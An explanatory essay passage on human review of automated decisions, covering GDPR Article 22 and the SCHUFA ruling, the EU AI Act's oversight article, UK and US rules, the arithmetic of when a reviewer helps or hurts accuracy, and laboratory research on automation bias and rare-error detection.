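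Fourteen emphasise human discretion. In Canada, for example, a human must make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Ten of the fourteen concern the US risk scores, and several of these are assurances from whoever developed or runs the tool. Arnold Ventures, which developed a score for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, stressed that judges don't have to follow it.

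The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The UK's data protection regulator warned that a decision can still count as solely automated if a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three components in them. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, which requires competence and the authority to override it. She must also understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information herself instead of depending on its recommendation. The bank can put the authority to override in a job description, but it is much harder to check whether an officer really weighs the information in each file.

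### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Many laws against solely automated decisions follow Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

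In 2018, European data protection authorities issued guidance on what the human must be able to do, which the article doesn't describe. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than "a token gesture". The authorities also tell organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, but they don't tell them to show that the human catches mistakes.

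The most important Article 22 ruling for loan applicants concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor credit score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only an outline and treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

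The judgment matters for human review because it can apply even when a person at the lender is in the loop throughout. If our loan officer turns down nearly everyone with a low score from an outside agency, the agency's scoring still falls under Article 22, even though she signs off on each decision. The court did not say how often she would have to depart from the score to change that. Setting a quota of overrides would be a poor solution because it would reward her for rejecting good advice.

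In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that it states when organisations may make solely automated decisions, rather than giving people a right not to be subject to them. The exception for contracts would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, describes the reviewer's work more fully. Article 14 requires companies that make high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the design must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. It must also enable her to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Another article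 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If both trust the machine for the same reason, they could still both miss close to one in ten.

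The maker must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation, but Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific definition of "effective" oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. The easiest way to achieve this is for a person to take over when the system fails. Detecting the system's errors is harder, and getting the person and the system to do better together than either does alone is the hardest. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

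The bank does not have to comply with any of this yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the duties in the Act's Chapter III, which contains Article 14. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and guidelines for applying the Act.

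### British and American rules

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament took this test from the regulator's guidance and made it law. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

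The same Act makes it easier to decide cases without a human reviewer. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. For other significant decisions, including most loans, a bank may let the model decide alone if it informs applicants and lets them make their case, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The bank does not have to show that the intervention corrects mistakes.

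US state laws on health insurance are more specific about who the reviewer must be and what she must consider. Insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and some have been accused of using software to deny care in bulk. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically and open the tool to state inspection. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial on grounds of medical necessity individually. The director must use independent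 medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Both laws focus on denials, so they direct reviewers' time to the mistakes most likely to harm patients. But neither sets a minimum review time per case or requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their reviewers stop. As with the AMA's billing classes, a signature alone does not show whether the doctor examined the case.

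The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do so by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on, so the directive does not always require a human in the loop to approve each attack. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's status and to activate and deactivate it. Unlike the rules on loans and insurance, the directive requires realistic testing before anyone uses the system, and senior officials must approve some weapons both before development and before fielding. But the tests are meant to show that the weapon works as commanders intend, which does not necessarily show that an operator would stop a mistaken attack.

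US railway rules go further in making companies examine the human part of the system. Crootof and colleagues describe rules that require designers of automatic train-stopping systems to allow for the operator's imperfect memory and limited capacity for information, and to warn her early enough to act. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can check them later. Under a similar rule, the bank might have to record that it expects officers to catch three in ten of the model's mistakes, then find out whether they do.

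### Green's objections and his alternative

One of Green's two objections to policies that rely on human oversight is that people can't do what the policies require. He concludes from laboratory experiments and court data that reviewers often accept bad advice and reject good advice, and that explaining the system to them seldom helps.

The other problem is that the policies make bad systems acceptable. Instead of defending an unreliable score, an agency can point out that staff are free to ignore it. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for assessing job seekers, but when the public objected, it called the algorithm just a "second opinion". If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who followed the score and not on the managers who chose the system.

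Green finds similar reasoning in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

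Green supports this second objection with examples but doesn't compare agencies that have a human oversight rule with agencies that don't, so we can't tell how many agencies would have dropped their systems without the rule. But the objection doesn't depend on reviewers being bad at their job. If police facial recognition is wrong because it puts people under surveillance, as he believes, a reviewer who catches every false match does nothing about the surveillance.

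He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to publish a written justification and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and whether tests show the algorithm is trustworthy.

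| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Before having people work with the algorithm, the agency would have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the agency's own staff. The agency would also monitor it after launch. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They have to publish a report on the proposed use and discuss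 it at a public meeting.

Green's proposal would close the gap most of these laws leave, because someone would have to show that the review works. It would be slow, though, and it would not apply to a private bank, which has no council to answer to. It is also unbalanced, because it leaves most decisions with people until research shows that an algorithm helps, while staff who decide without one never have to pass the same test, however poor their decisions are.

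### Reasons to keep a reviewer who does not improve accuracy

Even someone who accepts all of Green's evidence could want a human in the loop, because correcting errors is only one of the reviewer's jobs. Crootof and colleagues suggest there might be good reason to keep the judge at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately. A defendant may be owed an explanation from a person and the chance to answer it.

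The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, connects it with the democratic idea that whoever dispenses justice should be subject to the laws they apply. A judge could become a defendant, unlike a sentencing program. This reason for having a human judge doesn't depend on how many mistakes the judge or the program makes.

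Keeping a person in the loop to protect people's dignity can add many errors. In the bank's good year, having the officer review the model's recommendations led to five more wrong decisions in every hundred than letting the model decide alone. If the bank keeps her for the sake of dignity, the applicants who lose out might have preferred the right decision from a machine. Many people would accept the extra errors in a criminal court. There is much less reason to accept them when a city uses AI to predict which sewers need repair, where Crootof and colleagues see little direct effect on anyone's dignity.

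The argument also doesn't excuse rubber-stamping. A judge who adopts a score without reading the file has not listened to the defendant, and it is unfair to hold a reviewer accountable for accepting a score she had no time to check. An organisation that defends human review on these grounds should be able to show that its reviewers have time to read the files, can change the result, and hear from the people affected.

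A compromise is to let the machine decide and offer human review to anyone who asks, as the British rules now allow. The people who care most about a human decision can then have one, and the rest get a quick answer. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to pursue it.

### Humanwashing

A company can take advantage of this uncertainty by saying that a human is involved without saying what the human does. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase "human in the loop" reassures customers, but they don't learn from it what the person can see or change. One definition that Wilson and colleagues quote requires only human input "at some level", which would cover almost anything.

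They also argue that the law can reward the practice. Because Article 22 restricts only decisions that are solely automated, a company can benefit from claiming that a person took part. They see the same incentive in the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation for harm, which left out systems in which a human played a role. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. The SCHUFA judgment and the new British wording both weaken the incentive, since under either, a person's presence may not be enough to avoid the restrictions.

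Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the human in the loop is training the system or reviewing its decisions. If she is reviewing them, they recommend asking what effect she is supposed to have and what evidence there is that she has it. If she has no evident effect, they consider the claim that a human is in the loop likely to be humanwashing.

That test is a little too crude. The officer who phoned the applicant had no effect on the decision, but she told him why the bank had refused him, which might have helped him find the mistake. The bank would be humanwashing if it advertised her as a safeguard against errors, but not if it described her as someone who explains its decisions. A lack of evidence may also mean only that nobody has looked for it, and Wilson and colleagues do not measure how many companies make empty claims. To avoid the accusation, a bank could publish what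 its officers are allowed to change, how long they spend on each file, and how many planted errors they caught last year.

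## When a reviewer makes automated decisions better or worse

A reviewer improves automated decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she adds. This gets harder as the model improves, because she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right decisions that she could wrongly change. Simple arithmetic is enough to find the point where review stops being worthwhile. Research on control rooms and on the detection of faint signals helps explain why some reviewers do better than others.

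### The break-even error rate

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly changes. After her review, the remaining errors are those she missed and those she introduced:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

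Review therefore helps only if *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*). Suppose the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the model's errors and wrongly changes 3 per cent of its correct recommendations. The table shows the average results for 1,000 applications.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 |
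| 5% | 50 | 20 | about 28 | about 58 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 30 | about 36 |

The officer is equally skilled in every row. She breaks even when the model's error rate, *e*, equals *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 7 per cent here. Below that rate, the bank would make fewer mistakes without her. With a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she would add mistakes overall even if she corrected all ten errors, because she would still overturn about 30 correct recommendations.

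In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the table, about 77 per cent of the officer's overrides are right when the model's error rate is 20 per cent, but only about 41 per cent when it is 5 per cent. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for overruling a majority vote. The change in accuracy is the override rate multiplied by the difference between the share of overrides that correct a wrong decision and the share that reverse a right one.

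In practice *c* and *f* may change along with *e*. An officer who learns that the model is good may leave more of its correct recommendations alone, which would lower *f*. But she may also stop looking for errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors in laboratory experiments miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output can cost more to check. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI improves. To see why this might happen, suppose that checking a file properly takes effort worth £1 to the officer, and the bank pays her only for errors she catches. If she catches 40 per cent of them, the bonus needed to cover her effort is £12.50 per error when the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and £50 when it is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

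One experiment on detecting lies fits part of this theory. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90 per cent accuracy were right only 76 per cent of the time, so they must have overruled at least 14 correct predictions in every hundred cases. People who saw a weak model's predictions did not significantly improve on it, so the experiment doesn't show that review helps when the model is poor. The results may not apply to other kinds of review, because people are bad at spotting lies and a loan officer with a payslip has more to go on.

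The bank might do better by having her review only the files where the model's confidence is lowest. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 files contain 40 of the model's 50 errors. If she reviews only those 200, she repairs 16 errors and spoils about 5 correct recommendations, which leaves 39 errors instead of 58. But she never sees the errors the model makes with high confidence, such as those caused by a namesake's debts. The low-confidence files may also be hard for people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers before answering questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

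### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

So far every mistake has counted equally. Let *M* be the loss from an error the officer misses and *A* the loss from a false alarm, in which she changes a correct recommendation. Ignoring her salary, review is worthwhile if *Mce* > *Af*(1 − *e*).

Suppose she reviews 1,000 approvals, 50 of them wrong. A bad loan costs the bank £10,000, and turning away a good customer costs it £500 in lost profit. She stops 20 bad loans, which saves £200,000, and turns away 28 good customers, which costs £14,000. The bank makes more mistakes with her review, but it is £186,000 better off. With these costs, the break-even error rate falls from 7 per cent to just under 0.4 per cent.

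If she instead reviews 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong, she wins back 20 good customers, worth £10,000, but lets through 28 bad loans, which cost £280,000. With the same skill, she now loses the bank £270,000. The applicants would weigh these errors differently, since a wrong refusal could mean losing a house. California and Arizona made a similar choice about whose losses count when they required doctors to review insurers' denials of care.

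To drop the review safely, the bank would need evidence that the model's error rate is below the break-even rate, *q*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 3/*q* audited cases without an error, because a model with error rate *q* would get that many right only about one time in twenty. The bank would need about 43 clean audits if all mistakes cost the same, but about 800 for the approvals in the example. The same paper shows that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate can check too little. A language model acting as the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when told that the error rate was 3 per cent. The true rate was 30 per cent, and when the model knew that, it looked something up in every review. Human reviewers might not react as strongly.

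### Whether two checks are independent

A bank's software checks 1,000 forged payslips and misses 100. A loan officer working alone would miss 200 of the same payslips. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, she misses a fifth of the 100 it missed, so 20 forgeries get past both.

But a forgery good enough to fool the software may be more likely to fool her too. Suppose she misses 60 of those 100, along with 140 of the 900 that the software caught. She still misses 200 in total, but three times as many forgeries get past both checks. In general, if the two miss shares *a* and *b* of the forgeries, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

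share that both miss = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Here *r* is one third. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only when *r* is zero.

This assumes that she examines each payslip before she knows what the software found. If she sees a green tick first, she may look less closely at the forgeries the software missed, and hers is the only check left for those. If the tick makes her miss 85 of the 100, her check adds very little, even though she is as good at spotting forgeries as before. The bank could have her record her judgement before she sees the tick. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves.

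Even when two checks are independent, combining them reduces one kind of mistake and increases another. Suppose the model and the officer each approve 10 per cent of bad applicants and refuse 10 per cent of good ones. If both must approve a loan, only 1 per cent of bad applicants get one, but 19 per cent of good applicants are refused. If one approval is enough, 19 per cent of bad applicants get a loan and only 1 per cent of good applicants are refused. The economists Sah and Stiglitz analysed this choice in the 1980s. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

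In its first year, our breast-screening hospital used the arrangement in their title, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. In simulations, this arrangement could outperform both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people when people and the AI were similarly accurate. The advantage disappeared when people's mistakes closely matched both each other's and the AI's.

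In a companion paper, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared this arrangement with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. Separate judgements gave more accurate results in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed a second person.

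The independent tiebreakers did better overall because they sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements in which it was right, whereas people who received its advice changed their minds in only 34 per cent of such cases. The tiebreakers were worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI wrongly contradicted a person's correct answer, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, while people receiving advice kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time. Combining these averages suggests that, in 1,000 cases, people with advice rejected roughly 139 correct answers from the AI and 104 wrong ones. On those figures, they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, though the balance varied between datasets.

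### Sensitivity and the threshold for intervening

A reviewer may override too often because she can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, or because she intervenes on too little evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these causes using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise. Here, the signal is an error by the system. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can detect errors, and response bias is her tendency to report one given the evidence she perceives.

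In the standard version of the theory, correct and incorrect outputs each produce a bell curve of suspicion in the reviewer's mind, and she intervenes when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*).

The officer who corrects 40 per cent of errors and spoils 3 per cent of correct recommendations has a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.6. With the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold for overriding the model, she would correct 24 per cent of errors and spoil 1 per cent of correct recommendations. With a looser threshold, she would correct 64 per cent and spoil 10 per cent. When the model's error rate is 5 per cent, the stricter threshold produces a net reduction of about three errors per 1,000 decisions,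 while the looser one produces a net increase of 63.

There is also a best threshold, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines as the one that maximises the expected payoff. In terms of the loan example, she should intervene only if the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, where

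*β* = ((1 − *e*)/*e*) × (*A*/*M*).

If all mistakes are equally bad, *β* is 4 when the model's error rate is 20 per cent and 19 when it is 5 per cent. An officer who sets the best threshold for each model improves 59 decisions in 1,000 with the first but only about 4 with the second. So a better model is harder to improve, even for her. But she never has to make its decisions worse, because she can raise her threshold until she stops intervening.

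When missing a bad loan is 20 times as costly as turning away a good customer, *β* falls to 0.95, and she should intervene much more often. Reviewing the 1,000 approvals, she would stop 40 of the 50 bad loans and turn away about 206 good customers. The bank would make more than four times as many mistakes as with the model alone, but save about £297,000. An auditor who only counted errors would conclude that her reviews had made the decisions worse.

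The best threshold also depends on what the system has just reported. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an alarm should use two thresholds for concluding there is a problem, a lower one when the alarm has sounded and a higher one when it has not. Designers can shift a reviewer's threshold without meaning to. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement with the AI don't reveal such shifts. A bank testing a new screen should therefore measure *c* and *f* separately.

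Langer and colleagues apply the same theory to unfair outputs, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness. An officer can't correct unfair refusals consistently if the bank hasn't decided whether fairness means equal approval rates or equal treatment of people with the same finances. Some unfairness can't be seen in a single file. The officer might find every refusal reasonable and never learn that the model refuses one group twice as often as another with the same repayment record. For this problem, Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of oversight, in which developers monitor results across many cases and change the system.

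### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains how automation can make an operator's job harder. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, with some from aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators the rest, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

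Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than he does, since he has no good standard for judging those decisions.

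Meanwhile, the operator's skills fade. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, while beginners overshoot and correct. An expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant also gets harder to recall without use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would never acquire. Researchers have since tried to measure the loss of skill among doctors.

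When the machine fails, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions, which call for more skill than normal operation, and without an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most investment in operator training.

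The bank would face the same problem in a recession. After years of good recommendations, its officers would have to judge applicants themselves just when the old lending records were no longer a guide. The newer officers would never have done it before. But unlike a pilot, who can't stop flying, a bank can stop lending for a week while its staff work out what has gone wrong. An officer working through files also has more to do than someone watching a dial.

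A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve its decisions if she has information it lacks, such as that the applicant lost his job yesterday, so "impossible" is too strong as well. When the model's error rate is 5 per cent, she needs *c* to be more than 19 times *f*, which is demanding but doesn't require her to be more accurate than the model overall.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The bank could have its officers decide 20 files a week without the model. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A bank that tests its officers with planted errors runs the same risk, but could reduce it by telling them afterwards which errors it planted.

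In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Agents often ask their users for permission, and after enough requests, users stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of the evidence they cite for this concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays. Reviewing someone else's essay might not have the same effect.

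### What a reviewer needs to be effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce the risks of a system. She needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. She needs enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, so she must want to do the job properly.

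Our loan officer with an hour to look over 600 outgoing letters does badly on this test. She can pull any letter before five o'clock, but if the computer sends it the next morning anyway, she lacks causal power and has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". She lacks epistemic access to the mistake about the namesake's debts, because she can't check the original records in six seconds. Her attention will probably drift long before the 600th letter, which undermines her self-control. She may intend to protect applicants, but she has reasons not to intervene if the bank makes her write a report after every override and judges her on the number of letters she clears.

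Her chances would be much better if she had 60 letters a day, access to the original records and no report to write. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. They also hold that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible. If the bank blames an officer who lacks one of them, it is using her as a "moral crumple zone".

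The four conditions are hard to test as a definition, because one can always say that a reviewer who keeps missing errors lacked sufficient knowledge. They are more useful for finding out what to fix. For example, missing records limit a reviewer's sensitivity, while the report she must write raises her threshold for overriding, so she corrects fewer errors but also overrides fewer correct recommendations.

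Reviewers can lose motivation even without bad incentives. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the system's weak points or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops show how the reviewers experienced the work, but not which approach catches the most errors.

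### Predictions that data could refute

The error formula is arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it, but the claim that better systems are harder to improve also depends on how people behave and can be tested. A bank could give officers models with different error rates and measure *c* and *f* for each. If *f* fell fast enough as the model improved, review would keep helping. For example, if a model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and an officer corrects 40 per cent of its errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the officer spoils fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the model's correct recommendations.

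If the claim about independence is right, officers who see the model's answer first should repeat more of its mistakes than officers who judge the same files before seeing it. If a randomised comparison found no difference, hiding the answer would be a waste of time.

Signal detection theory predicts that a warning to "be more careful" will mostly move the threshold, so *c* and *f* will rise together. Better information should raise *c* without raising *f*. If the warning had the same effect, it would have improved officers' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and the bank would have a very cheap way to improve its reviews.

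If Bainbridge is right, officers who regularly decide files without the model will cope better when it fails. The bank could test this by randomly assigning some officers to decide 20 files a week without the model and, after a year, giving all officers a set of files on which the model performs badly. If the officers who practised do no better, either skill fades more slowly than she feared or 20 files a week is too little practice to preserve it.

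## Laboratory experiments on people checking automated advice

Researchers running laboratory experiments choose cases with known answers and often plant the errors themselves, so they can count how many wrong recommendations people correct and how many right ones they wrongly override. A bank seldom knows which of its officers' overrides were right, so it can't easily do the same. Researchers can also compare people who have a system with people who don't. But most participants have been students or paid volunteers doing an unfamiliar job.

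### Omission and commission errors in a simulated cockpit

The best-known experiment on automation bias used a simple flight simulator. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a computer to monitor the flight and recommend actions with students who had only the instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA details an experiment with the same design and number of students (80).

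Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. The students had to respond to 100 events over about an hour. The automated aid announced events and gave instructions for responding, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges never did.

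Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (commission errors), although the correct reading was on the screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, though, students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses and students without it about 72. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses and students without it 83.7. So the aid prevented about 11 mistakes per student and caused about six. Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which was true of the events on which the aid failed but not of the whole flight. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation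 Today, 2000) treats the gap as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. That is reasonable if the events an aid misses are the ones that cause crashes, but a count of correct responses doesn't show whether they are.

The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. The students scored 88.7, so their checking added almost nothing.

These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. However, those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more.

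In a follow-up experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The researchers reported in 2000 that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, the pattern the FAA describes in its advice on training.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. The warning made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

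### Why people miss rare errors

A good model makes few mistakes, so checking its output is like screening airport luggage for knives. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a target such as a tool. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one. They missed 30 per cent of the targets when only 1 per cent of the pictures contained one, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem.

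Researchers have repeated the result many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell targets from clutter and how high they set their threshold for reporting a target. When targets were rare, people told them from clutter about as well but set a much higher threshold. The shift was no smaller among radiologists and airport security officers than among novices. Its true size is uncertain because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

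Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a target is sensible when targets are rare, unless a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a knife on an aircraft or a £10,000 loan to a fraudster. The loan officer may have adjusted to how often errors occur without allowing for the harm they do.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Telling a bank officer after each file that the model was right again might therefore make her slower to object next time. But many reviewers at work get little feedback, so experiments that give it constantly may exaggerate the problem.

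The obvious remedies have done poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several that Wolfe and his colleagues tried, including making people slow down and giving them a partner. The only one that worked was mixing short bursts of common targets, with feedback, into the normal run of rare ones. It also produced more false alarms, which is consistent with people becoming readier to report a target but no better at seeing one. A bank that plants errors in its officers' files to keep them alert should therefore expect them to overturn some good recommendations as well as catch errors. In the simulated screening of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not increase the share of targets people found beyond what a second screener achieved.

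### Risk scores and stereotypes

Lawmakers want accuracy from reviewers, but they also hope reviewers will notice when a system treats people unfairly. Several experiments have tested this with decisions like those that public bodies, employers and banks make.

Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen (2019) ran experiments in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would get into trouble before trial and whether borrowers would repay. Some participants saw a risk score, which generally made their predictions more accurate. But they couldn't judge how accurate either the score or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the score more when it was more reliable. In one of the experiments on defendants, seeing the score led people to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Judges could therefore use a score in a biased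 way even if their court had carefully checked it for bias.

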